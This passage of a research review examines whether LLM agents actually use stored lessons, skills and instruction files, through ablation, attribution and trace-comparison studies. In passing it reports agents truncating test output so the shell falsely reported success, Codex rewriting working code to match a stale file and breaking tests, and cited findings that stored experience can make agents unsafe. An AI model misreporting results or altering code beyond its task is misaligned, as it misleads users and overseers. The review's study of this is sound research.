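These failures count against the claim that agents disregard lessons, because a lesson that draws an agent away from its task has influenced the agent. In one example, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson, did not open the details and gave the visible total. Without lessons, it opened the details of a different order and gave that order's total.

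The percentages also allow a rough count of changed outcomes. For Gemini, the smallest numbers of failures that produce them are 31, 22, 15 and 16, or 84 of the 584 tasks on the four sites. If these are the same runs as in the main comparison, more than 84 tasks must have changed from failure to success with lessons, because the agent did better with them overall. The outcome therefore changed on at least 169 tasks, or 29%. Some of these changes are certainly random, but as with the data-science skills, many outcomes can change even when the average effect is small.

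Some of the labels are questionable too. A language model judged whether these runs succeeded, and it accepted the agent's answer to the refund question in the run without lessons. But another example in the paper shows an order with the same number and total, placed in May 2023, so the user couldn't have cancelled it in 2022. The agent with lessons did choose an order from October 2022, but the judge rejected its answer as incomplete.

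In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined individual lessons more directly. They had an agent write a free-form lesson after each task, then compared its results with and without that lesson in memory. The test cases included similar tasks on which the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but to which it didn't apply, and tasks the agent had already solved.

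Many lessons improved results on the tasks they were meant for and worsened them on lookalike tasks. Vague, broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and narrowing a harmful lesson often reduced the harm while keeping its benefit. These results support Zhao and colleagues' complaint about the quality of lessons, but suggest that poor lessons fail in a different way. An agent may apply a vague lesson too widely, and the gains on some tasks and losses on others can cancel out in an average.

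### Attention to the current run

The second proposed cause concerns how the model processes its context. Zhao and colleagues used a gradient-based attribution method, which estimates how strongly each part of the context influences the model's output. They applied it to Qwen3 models running ExpeL in ALFWorld. In the version they used for long contexts, it works as follows:

1. Take the context just before the agent's final action, and divide it into the standing instructions, the lessons, the raw records and the current run.
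2. Calculate the loss L, a number that is higher when the model considers the output less likely.
3. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, e. Calculate how quickly L would change if these numbers changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
4. Average the size of the gradient over all the tokens in each part.

For a part S containing n tokens, the score is

score(S) = (1/n) × Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

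where the sum covers the tokens in S, and the double bars stand for the size of the gradient. Lessons scored low whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Raw records had a moderate, stable score. The current run had the highest score in the model's later layers, the last stages of its processing.

This is consistent with the lessons having little influence, but it's weaker evidence than changing the text and rerunning the agent. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, while deleting a lesson is a large one. The method also covers only the final action. By the time an agent puts the bottle on the toilet, it no longer needs advice about where to look for bottles, even if that advice determined its first actions.

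When Zhao and colleagues emptied the lessons, the score for that part of the context rose in the early and middle layers, so the score can be high even when there are no lessons for the model to use. They think the model initially treats the empty slot as potentially informative because of its position or formatting.

### Tasks that the agent can do anyway

The third proposed cause is that models already know enough to do some tasks without stored experience. To test this, Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with altered memory on 100 questions from each of two more question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

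| Experience | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 60 | 48 | 37 |
| Raw, emptied | 65 | 58 | 43 | 42 |
| Raw, shuffled | 63 | 55 | 46 | 42 |
| Raw, irrelevant | 63 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
| Condensed, emptied | 63 | 60 | 47 | 34 |
| Condensed, corrupted | 64 | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| Condensed, irrelevant | 65 | 59 | 45 | 40 |
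| Condensed, symbols | 64 | 56 | 45 | 44 |

Neither kind of experience made a clear difference. No score in the table is more than seven points from its baseline, and with 100 questions and a score near 50%, two runs can easily differ by that much by chance. On MuSiQue, all seven interventions lowered the larger model's score, but six of the seven raised the smaller model's. Random variation would explain this pattern better than any effect of the experience.

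But the explanation that the models already knew enough doesn't fit MuSiQue very well, because both models got more than half of those questions wrong and had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps the experience didn't contain what they needed. A record of one successful search won't supply the missing fact for an unrelated question, and a model would probably look up an exact name without being advised to.

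No condition damaged both the records and the lessons, either. The lessons come from earlier runs, so they may overlap with the records. If they do, damaging only one could have no effect, as with duplicate rules.

### How much the interventions destroyed

The printed examples show that the interventions differed in severity. Corruption was meant to make the lessons incoherent, but 49 of the 54 words remain in the example. An agent could still understand both pieces of advice and follow them exactly. If that example is typical, the result for corrupted lessons is very weak evidence about whether agents use them.

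The symbols are a much better test because they leave the agent no advice to follow. The irrelevant statements about art and literature also remove the advice, but they are an imperfect placebo because they replace 54 words with only 12.

The changes to the raw records were more drastic. In the irrelevant example, the searches have nothing to do with the question, and "yes" isn't a possible answer to a question about a birthplace. An agent that imitated this record would do worse than one with no record. Shuffling changes the record less than the word suggests, because the steps keep their numbers and the two searches stay in order.

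Unlike lessons, the records ExpeL retrieves also serve as worked examples, so emptying them removes a demonstration of how to write commands as well as the procedure for the task. This could explain part of the gap between records and lessons. But irrelevant records were just as damaging, so if they show the same commands, this can't explain the whole gap. Verma and colleagues' agents likewise failed almost completely in ALFWorld when their examples came from a different kind of task.

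The finding about raw records is therefore well supported for ALFWorld. Agents there depend on seeing a suitable procedure, and the loss of 41 tasks is far too large to be chance. The finding doesn't extend to every task, as the multi-hop questions show.

The tests support a narrower conclusion about lessons, which is that the content these systems wrote added little to average success on these tasks. This matters because the systems are meant to raise success rates. But it doesn't show that agents ignore lessons, and even less that they would ignore a lesson with specific instructions. Both printed ExpeL lessons give generic advice about searching, and none of the interventions tested a lesson with an arbitrary convention, such as the footer code.

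Stored experience could also make an agent behave less safely without changing its success rate on ordinary tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) finds that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe in high-risk situations, and attributes this to the experience being mainly about carrying out tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies memory as one of four routes by which self-evolving agents can develop harmful behavior.

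### Letting the agent ask for its experience

In May 2026, several of the same researchers co-wrote *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team suspected that timing was part of the problem, since most systems add experience either once at the start or at every step. Their method, ExpWeaver, tells the agent that it may consult past experience. If the agent writes a marker word in its reasoning, the program searches the store and adds the results before the next action.

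They then tested whether this experience mattered. In the emptied condition, the agent could still request experience but received none. In another condition, the program supplied real experience at random steps, about as often as the agent would have requested it. The table gives scores averaged over three runs for ReasoningBank, which contains only lessons.

| Model and task | Lessons on request | Requests return nothing | Lessons at random steps |
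|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

Withholding the lessons lowered all six scores, by about three points on average. The same test on G-Memory, which mixes records and lessons, lowered another six scores by 1.3 to 8.0 points. Each comparison has its own baseline, so twelve drops out of twelve would be very unlikely if the experience had no effect, although any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

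Lessons inserted at random steps were usually worse than no lessons. Across both systems, the random condition scored below the emptied one in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in one. The same store can therefore help or hurt depending on when its text enters the context. If the lessons in the original ReasoningBank experiment sometimes arrived when the agent didn't need them, the results would have understated their value.

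The new results don't overturn the old ones, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test irrelevant lessons or symbols this time. An agent that asks for help and gets an empty reply might do worse because the reply is empty, regardless of what the lessons would have told it. Answering some requests with irrelevant lessons as long as the real ones would distinguish the effect of an empty reply from the effect of losing the lessons' content.

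With ReasoningBank in ALFWorld, agents mostly asked for help at the first step, and asked again later when they repeatedly failed to find an object. Requests tended to come when the model was uncertain what to write, as measured by high entropy (probability spread over many possible next tokens). This is another reason to distrust an attribution score taken just before the final action.

How often an agent made queries depended heavily on the model. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 queries per ALFWorld task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.82. Zhao and colleagues report that stronger models make fewer queries, but Kimi-K2.5 averaged 2.31 per task with G-Memory, more than Qwen3-32B did.

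GPT-5.2's average with ReasoningBank was 0.00 on all three tasks in the table. It practically never opened its store of lessons, so its runs with ExpWeaver were effectively runs without experience, except for an added sentence offering it. If ExpWeaver improved GPT-5.2's results over having no store, the improvement would have to come from that sentence or from chance rather than from the lessons.

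## Changing one instruction and looking for its trace

To test whether an agent uses a particular line, an experimenter can choose the line and the measure more carefully than Zhao and colleagues could with stored lessons. The line should require something the agent wouldn't do by default, and following it should leave a trace that a simple search can find. If the experimenter changes the line and the trace changes to match, the agent used the line.

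### Three versions of the footer code

The footer code in the release-notes skill is a suitable line. Suppose an experimenter runs the agent 20 times with the original skill, 20 times with RN-2M8 in place of RN-7Q4, and 20 times with the line deleted. These are invented counts:

| Line in the skill | Notes end with RN-7Q4 | Notes end with RN-2M8 | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (RN-7Q4) | 17 | 0 | 3 |
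| Changed (RN-2M8) | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The agent never writes a code when the line is absent, and it writes whichever code the line contains when it is present. There are 10 × 26 × 10 = 2,600 codes of this form, so even one RN-2M8 in the second row would be hard to explain by chance. Khatri's simulations showed that establishing a difference in pass rates takes far more data. The counts also show how often the agent follows the line, which here was in 33 of 40 runs.

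The second row matters most when the code could come from somewhere else. Suppose the project still contains old release notes ending in RN-7Q4, and the agent copies the code from them in 12 of the 20 runs without the line. Deleting the line then lowers the number of runs with RN-7Q4 only from 17 to 12, which makes the line look unimportant. But if the agent writes RN-2M8 in 16 of the 20 runs with the changed line, the line evidently overrides the old notes. If the agent kept writing RN-7Q4 instead, it would be following the old notes and ignoring the skill.

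This test doesn't work for "Write clearly and keep the reader in mind". There is no string to search for, so someone has to grade the notes for clarity. The agent also probably writes clearly anyway, in which case the first and third rows would look the same. Changing the line to "Write obscurely" might well make the notes worse, which would show that the agent acts on this part of the file. But it wouldn't show that the original advice helps, because the notes would be the same without it.

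### A comment in every function

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes an experiment very similar to the footer-code test. An instruction file told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A script checked the first line of each function. The 1,650 sessions covered two TypeScript projects and three Claude models, and produced 16,050 functions.

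Without an instruction file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. When a 250-line file had the instruction near the top, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in 67.7% of 529 functions. McMillan didn't try a different comment, but the baseline of zero leaves little doubt that this one came from the instruction.

The study mainly tested whether the layout of instruction files matters. McMillan varied one feature at a time, and the table shows the share of functions with the comment for each variation.

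| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect. For position and number of files, effects of up to about six points remain possible. The contradicting instruction banned comments inside functions, so it's surprising that it made no difference. McMillan cautions that a contradiction closer in wording to the original might have had more effect.

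The task mattered much more than the layout. The agent wrote the comment in 84.4% of functions when building a button component, but in only 45.1% when reorganizing an existing sidebar. On some tasks it also complied less as the session went on. When it built an analytics dashboard, it put the comment in 98% of the component-file functions that were among the first three it wrote, 66% of those from the fourth to the fifteenth, and 14% of later ones. Compliance did not decline overall when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and recommends replicating it before relying on it. If it holds up, an experimenter who checks only the start of a session will overestimate how closely the agent follows an instruction.

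Pass rates would not have shown any of this. After accounting for the task, McMillan detected no relationship between writing the comment and passing the task's tests. The agent's messages were also a poor guide to whether it followed the instruction. It mentioned the instruction in only 112 of 1,150 runs, and 28% of the functions in those runs still lacked the comment.

### Commands and paths in real skills

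An audit comment is artificial, but many real skills contain rules that leave a similar mark, such as a rule about which command to run or which file to read. Wang and colleagues tested such rules in their study of revised skills, using requests that needed them. Across 16 open-weight models and 300 requests, the revision that added the rule raised the share of answers containing the required name by an average of 41 percentage points. Deleting a rule lowered that share by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models.

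The effect depended on what other information the model had. The revision raised compliance by 51 to 66 points when the old skill didn't mention the command or path, but by only 8 points when it already did. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 12 points where maintainers had removed it as a duplicate, and by 58 where they had replaced it with a different rule.

The same happened when agents had to act instead of just answering. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks in real repositories and checked whether they ran the required command or used the required file. With the new version of the skill, the share of tasks in which they did so rose by 23 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62% to 81%.

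Wang and colleagues found 55 rules that made no detectable difference for at least half the models, and they identified two reasons for this. For 27 of the rules, the models were mostly doing what the rule required before it was added. For the other 28, the models didn't do what the rule required, with or without it in the prompt. A removal test finds no detectable effect in either group, so it helps to check the compliance rate as well as the change in it. A maintainer could consider deleting a rule from the first group, but a rule from the second probably needs rewriting.

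### The old Hugging Face command

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the default was out of date. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had replaced its `huggingface-cli` command with `hf` and published a skill explaining the new command. The agent had to repair a script that used the old command throughout, and was told that the script relied on an outdated tool and no longer worked.

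Without the skill, the agent still used `huggingface-cli` for every operation, including `huggingface-cli whoami` to check the user's identity. With the skill, it wrote `hf auth whoami` and didn't use the old name anywhere. This comparison covers one task and removes the whole skill, so it can't show which line caused the change. The old name may have come from the script itself as well as from the model's training.

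The case comes from a larger experiment that covered 19 combinations of model and agent program and about 1,000 tasks generated from about 500 public skills. Shaposhnikov and colleagues work at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each result out of 100 for completing the task and, separately, for following the skill's preferences. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8's score for completing the task rose from 93.3 to 97.5, and its score for following the preferences from 59.8 to 88.0.

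Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the second gain is partly built in, because they derived the scoring criteria from the skills. Without seeing the skills, Opus 4.8 still earned nearly 60 of the 100 points for following them. With the skills it scored 88.0, but about two-thirds of those points came from doing what it would have done anyway, so that score alone could easily lead a reader to credit the skills with too much.

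### Separating compliance from coincidence

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed around this problem. Its library has 642 rules for agents, drawn partly from a survey of real project files. Each rule is labeled as with the models' default behavior, against it, or neutral. To assign the labels, Huang and colleagues had nine models do tasks without the rule and recorded whether the models satisfied it anyway. They used these results to label a rule if at least five of the nine models agreed. This settled 287 rules, and most of the others kept labels from earlier curation. The final library has 115 rules with the default, 282 against it and 245 neutral.

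The benchmark then gives agents 25 to 35 rules at a time, spread over places such as the system prompt, an instruction file and the user's request. Each rule that the task gives an opportunity to test gets its own verdict. Let z be 1 if the agent followed a rule on a given task and 0 if it broke it. The metric, called against-prior accuracy, is

AP-Acc = (1/N) × Σ z

where the sum covers only the N verdicts on rules labeled as against the default. Ordinary accuracy uses the same formula with all the verdicts. If an agent follows all five rules that match its default and three of five that don't, its accuracy is 80% and its AP-Acc is 60%.

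Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, three times each. All 12 did worse on the rules that went against the default. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | All rules | Rules against the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |

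The gap ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.8. This understates the difference between rules against the default and all other rules, because the first column includes both. Rules against the default make up about 52% of the verdicts in that column, so the difference is roughly 5.8 ÷ 0.48, or 12 points.

So ordinary accuracy includes some cases where agents matched a rule by coincidence. But even the lowest-scoring model followed about two-thirds of the rules that went against the default, which is hard to explain unless agents use much of what they load.

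AP-Acc is still only an approximate measure of whether a model uses a rule. The labels describe what most of the nine models did, so a model with different habits could satisfy an "against" rule by coincidence. Rules against the default may also be harder to follow for other reasons. A more direct measure would subtract each model's compliance rate when the rule is absent from its rate when the rule is present.

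Some of the verdicts may also be wrong. GPT-5.2 helped decide 87% of them, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts they could compare. However, when Huang and colleagues used only verdicts from automatic checks, all 12 models still showed the gap, and its average rose to 13.1 points. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the AI judge, though its size varies with which rules are included.

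In a separate pilot with nine older models, Huang and colleagues placed two incompatible rules in different parts of the context, then swapped them to cancel out any preference for either rule. The models followed rules in instruction files, system prompts and user requests about equally often. They usually followed these over rules in tool descriptions, and they followed rules in skill descriptions least often. The pilot covered only four conflicts, all about style, and only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order.

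### When the file and the code disagree

An outdated instruction file creates the same kind of conflict by accident. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used logging. Each project came with a request for a new feature that involved four or five choices between such conventions.

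There were 16 kinds of choice, and each appeared in both directions. For example, in some projects the file required `print` and the code used logging, and in others it was the reverse. A model that preferred logging would therefore follow the file about as often as the code. Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol, each did every project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

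In the first condition, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

The agents had noticed the code. Claude Code pointed out in 79 of its 80 final replies that the file and the code disagreed, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex mentioned the disagreement in only two replies. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Claude Code passed the tests in all 80 of its runs, so its pass rate would not have revealed the outdated file.

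In the second condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which both agents load for every project. The sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and neither agent rewrote any existing code.

Xu and Wu give three reasons why agents follow the stale file:

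1. People write descriptions of the code as commands. "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code once looked, but it still reads as an order after the code has changed.
2. The agent program inserts the instruction file into the context as an instruction, while the code arrives only as the output of a tool when the agent opens a file.
3. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, which protects agents from malicious commands hidden in files and web pages.

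The results fit this explanation but test it only indirectly. An explicit written rule might override an implicit pattern in the code no matter where the rule appears. To check this, Xu and Wu could have put the same outdated line in a README that the agent opens with a tool. If the agent then followed the code, the way it received the line would probably explain the difference.

Their experiment also had no condition without the conflicting lines, so it doesn't show what the agents would have done with only the code as a guide. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) included that condition in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. The existing code in their projects followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents. They gave the agent a written standard that agreed with the code, no standard, or one that prescribed a worse practice, and ran ten trials of each. The agent chose the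 better practice in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard prescribed the worse practice.

This is the three-version test from the release-notes example, and the standard completely determined the outcome in both directions. The 33% means that the agent usually departed from the surrounding code when nothing told it to follow it. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. They hadn't planned this comparison, and it covers a limited set of conventions. But the results with a standard were the same in every trial, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

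### What an outdated command costs

A wrong convention shows up in the finished code, whereas a wrong path or command usually causes an error that the agent can work around. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from the instruction files of active projects: a test command, part of a procedure for adding a component, and the location of some code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

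| Line | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents clearly used the first two lines. In the 20 runs in the last column, they guessed the old folder from the way the project was organized, even without the line. The file may therefore not account for all 55 runs in the stale condition, which is why the removed version is needed. The third line had no effect, but none of its tasks required the file it pointed to, so an agent might well follow it on a different task.

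The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. But Sonnet made more tool calls per task with the outdated test command (7.8) than with the corrected one (5.8). Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also made 7.8 calls per task when the command was removed, since it then had to work out how to run the tests.

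The failure was also easy to miss. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that made the shell report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The agents nearly always found the right tests eventually, but none corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next agent to work on the project would run into the same problem.

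### Why general advice gives a different result

These results suggest that agents do pay attention to the content of their files, yet some of the null results come from the same agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues found that it did as well with randomly chosen rule files as with hand-written ones. McMillan found that it wrote the `// @tracked` comment in 54.9% of functions with the instruction and in none of 544 without it.

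The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of text and measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted fixed bugs, and most of their rules were general programming practice that a capable model already knows. McMillan counted occurrences of a comment that no model would write unprompted. Gloaguen and colleagues showed that an agent can follow its file without fixing more bugs.

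The same is largely true of the condensed lessons about how to search, and of SkillCenter, where skills made no difference on ordinary tasks but were decisive for undocumented conventions. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report smaller gains for skills that mostly state guidelines and best practices than for those that prescribe a workflow. Skills for testing and code quality raised the score for following their preferences by 16.7 points, compared with 38.1 for media and file processing. But these skills were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

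A null result for general advice is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent would follow a specific, unusual instruction in the same file. Likewise, an agent that reliably adds a footer code may not benefit from the paragraph of advice above it.

Which instructions count as unusual also changes over time. A model trained on enough recent scripts will probably write `hf` without being told, and removing the Hugging Face skill will then make no difference. Experimenters therefore need to repeat the runs without the instruction for each new model.

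## Comparing what agents do, step by step, with and without a skill

A pass rate doesn't show how an agent reached its result. Suppose two agents both write release notes with the right three headings. One reads the version history and writes the file. The other has loaded a skill, and it reads the history twice, drafts a template, fills it in, checks every line and adds a second file explaining its choices. Both pass a check on the headings, although the second agent cost more to run and left an extra file in the project. Similarly, Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made agents search and test more without fixing more bugs.

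Dong and colleagues looked at why one agent used far more time or tokens than the other in their 182 pairs of runs where both passed. In 114 pairs, the agent that used more was carrying out procedure that the task didn't need, most often excessive checking (67 pairs) or an overly elaborate way of building the result (30 pairs). The extra text in the context explained the difference in only 46 pairs.

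Agents also depart from the skills they load. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared traces from nine combinations of model and agent program and found that agents skipped steps, adapted them, or added their own. On 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. With nine combinations per task, chance alone would produce some of these reversals, but the traces suggest that others occurred because some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure.

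### Lining up two traces

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a skill written for the task and once without. A program then compared the two traces:

1. It sorts every event into reading, writing, searching, running a command or reasoning.
2. It divides each trace into phases: orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finishing. Edits that follow a failed test count as debugging, for example.
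3. It matches the phases of the two traces using dynamic time warping, a method for aligning sequences that move at different speeds.
4. Within matched phases, it pairs stretches of work in which the agent's written reasoning uses similar words.
5. It records a divergence if the paired stretches act on different files, write different content or get different results, or if an action appears in only one trace.
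6. It makes a separate search for files that the agent wrote with the skill and never touched without it.

Fixed rules then compare each divergence with the skill's text and assign labels. A divergence can get several labels or none.

| Label | What the rule looks for | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case prompting | Extra safeguards for a case that the skill lists | 3.80 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill that doesn't fit the project | 3.76 |
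| Concept bleed | Unrequested work that resembles an unrelated part of the skill | 2.02 |
| Redundant exploration | More work that leads to the same result | 0.86 |
| Procedural scaffolding | A step from the skill that the agent omits without it | 0.22 |

With the skills, the share of tests passed rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and it didn't change on 45 of the 49 tasks. The same pairs of traces contained 696 divergences, and the rules gave them 522 labels. About 84% of the divergences came during orientation and implementation.

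Zhou and colleagues emphasize that 80% of the labels fell on the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without a skill, which left almost no room for the pass rate to improve. But those tasks were also 76% of the total, so the labels were spread fairly evenly, with 11.2 per task in this group and 9.2 per task on the ten tasks with a middling pass rate. The result shows that this benchmark was too easy to reveal much benefit from a skill, not that skills change an agent's behavior more on easy tasks.

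### A skipped check and a copied template

The agent did worse with a skill on only one task, where the skill was about writing prompts for language models. It passed every test without the skill but only 80% with it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the skill's last step, which is to commit and document the work. They think the agent treated this step as the end of the job and stopped, whereas without the skill it kept validating.

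The traces support part of this. With or without the skill, the agent ran the test suite once and then ran its own evaluation script. With the skill, it then looked at the output and stopped. Without the skill, it went on to write the README, run the script again and delete a leftover file.

It is less clear that the skill's last step was responsible. With the skill, the agent wrote the README before the script, so it didn't stop when it reached the documentation. The published comparison of the two traces doesn't show a commit either. The agent may just have stopped earlier in one run than in the other. Running the task several more times with the last step deleted from the skill would test whether that step was responsible. None of the five labels applied to this case, so the rules didn't flag the only skill with which the agent scored lower.

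The largest improvement came with a skill for writing robust shell scripts. The agent passed 73% of the tests without it and 91% with it, which would be consistent with 8 and 10 out of 11 tests. It copied the skill's template almost word for word, including the line `set -Eeuo pipefail`, which tells a script to stop when a command fails. It also wrote a test file and a document called DEFENSIVE_PATTERNS.md, neither of which it produced without the skill.

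The rules applied the surface-anchoring label, which is for harmful copying, ten times here. But the result improved, and Zhou and colleagues accept that some of the copied lines were correct. The rule seems to detect copying better than it detects harm, so the average of 3.76 per task probably overstates how much damage the skills did.

Copied text is still some of the best evidence in a trace that the agent used the skill, if the agent wouldn't have written the same text anyway. Many programmers begin their scripts with a line much like this one, so the model may sometimes write it without the skill, and one run isn't enough to tell how often.

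### Two runs without a skill also differ

On one task involving Clojure code, the agent scored the same with and without the skill, but the program found 28 divergences between the runs. Most of the divergences shown in the published comparison are searches. The agent looked for the same features in both runs, but used different search terms and opened different files. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the skill's advice about tools. They may be right, but two runs without any skill could easily differ in the same way.

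They acknowledge that their pairs don't control for random variation and call the comparison descriptive. Even so, they treat the divergences as effects of the skills. To find out how many really are, an experimenter needs pairs of runs under the same condition. Let D(a, b) be the average number of divergences between a run under condition a and a run under condition b. The number beyond ordinary variation is then

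D(skill, none) − ½ × [D(none, none) + D(skill, skill)]

Suppose there are 14 divergences between a run with the skill and a run without it, 11 between two runs without it, and 13 between two runs with it. The two same-condition pairs average 12 divergences, so the excess is 14 − 12 = 2, and most of the 14 would have appeared anyway. The formula averages both kinds of same-condition pair because a skill can make an agent more or less consistent without changing what it typically does.

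This calculation needs at least two runs per condition on each task. Zhou and colleagues originally planned three runs per condition on 17 tasks (102 runs), but chose to cover all 49 tasks with one run per condition (98 runs). This left no pairs of runs on the same task under the same condition.

Same-condition pairs can also test the labels. An experimenter could take two runs without the skill, mark one as having had it, and apply the rules. Any label that appears is a false alarm, because the agent never saw the skill's text. The edge-case prompting label would probably produce quite a few false alarms, since an agent may add a safeguard in one run and omit it in the next.

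Another problem with the count of extra files is that it is one-sided. The separate search found 112 cases in which the agent wrote to a file only when it had the skill, but the program doesn't search for files the agent wrote only without the skill. Skills may well lead agents to write more files, but this count would be above zero even if they didn't.

Token use also varies between single runs. Runs with a skill used 1.91 times as many tokens on average, but the median ratio was only 1.09. The ratio was 22 on one task and 0.01 on another. A skill is unlikely to save 99% of the work on a task where the score stayed at 50%, so the 0.01 more likely comes from a run that broke off early or an error in recording the tokens. The costly pairs from Dong and colleagues also compare single runs, and they were selected because the cost more than doubled, so some may reflect an unusually long run.

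### Checking the trace against the skill's steps

Another approach is to compare the trace with the skill itself. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested popular public skills for making presentations, posters, websites, charts and reports. By default, agents opened the skill in only about 48% of sampled cases, but telling them to use it raised this to 94%. Claude Opus 4.6 then divided the skills that had an explicit workflow into steps and, for each run in which the agent had read the skill, judged whether the agent had followed, skipped or contradicted each step.

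Agents skipped some steps they had read and sometimes did something quite different from what the skill prescribed, even when the request told them to use it. Four researchers checked a sample of the automatic scores for the finished work and mostly agreed with them. They didn't check the judgments about steps, so the error rate for those judgments is unknown.

Skipping a step isn't necessarily a mistake. One presentation skill strictly limits how much can go on a slide, and Ying and colleagues found that decks made with it tended to leave out required content. An agent that ignored the limit might have produced a better deck.

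They also compared how varied the finished designs were with and without a skill, using a score that is roughly a count of distinct styles. With one poster skill, average quality rose only from 3.95 to 4.05 out of 5, but the variety score fell by 2.75. All four poster skills reduced variety, and three of them also lowered average quality. Because this method compares whole groups of designs, an ordinary difference between two runs isn't counted as an effect of the skill.

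### A score for adherence

Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, calculated an adherence score for 11 skills in areas such as privacy law and clinical reporting, where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly. GPT-5 listed each skill's requirements and the order they had to follow, and experts in the field corrected the lists. Four models (Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B) attempted 33 tasks three times each. GPT-5 then judged from the traces which requirements each run had met:

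adherence = requirements met ÷ requirements that apply to the task

The models averaged between 26.2% and 54.0%. Rewriting the skills didn't help much. After 45 rounds of automatic revision aimed at raising this score, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.6% to 37.2%.

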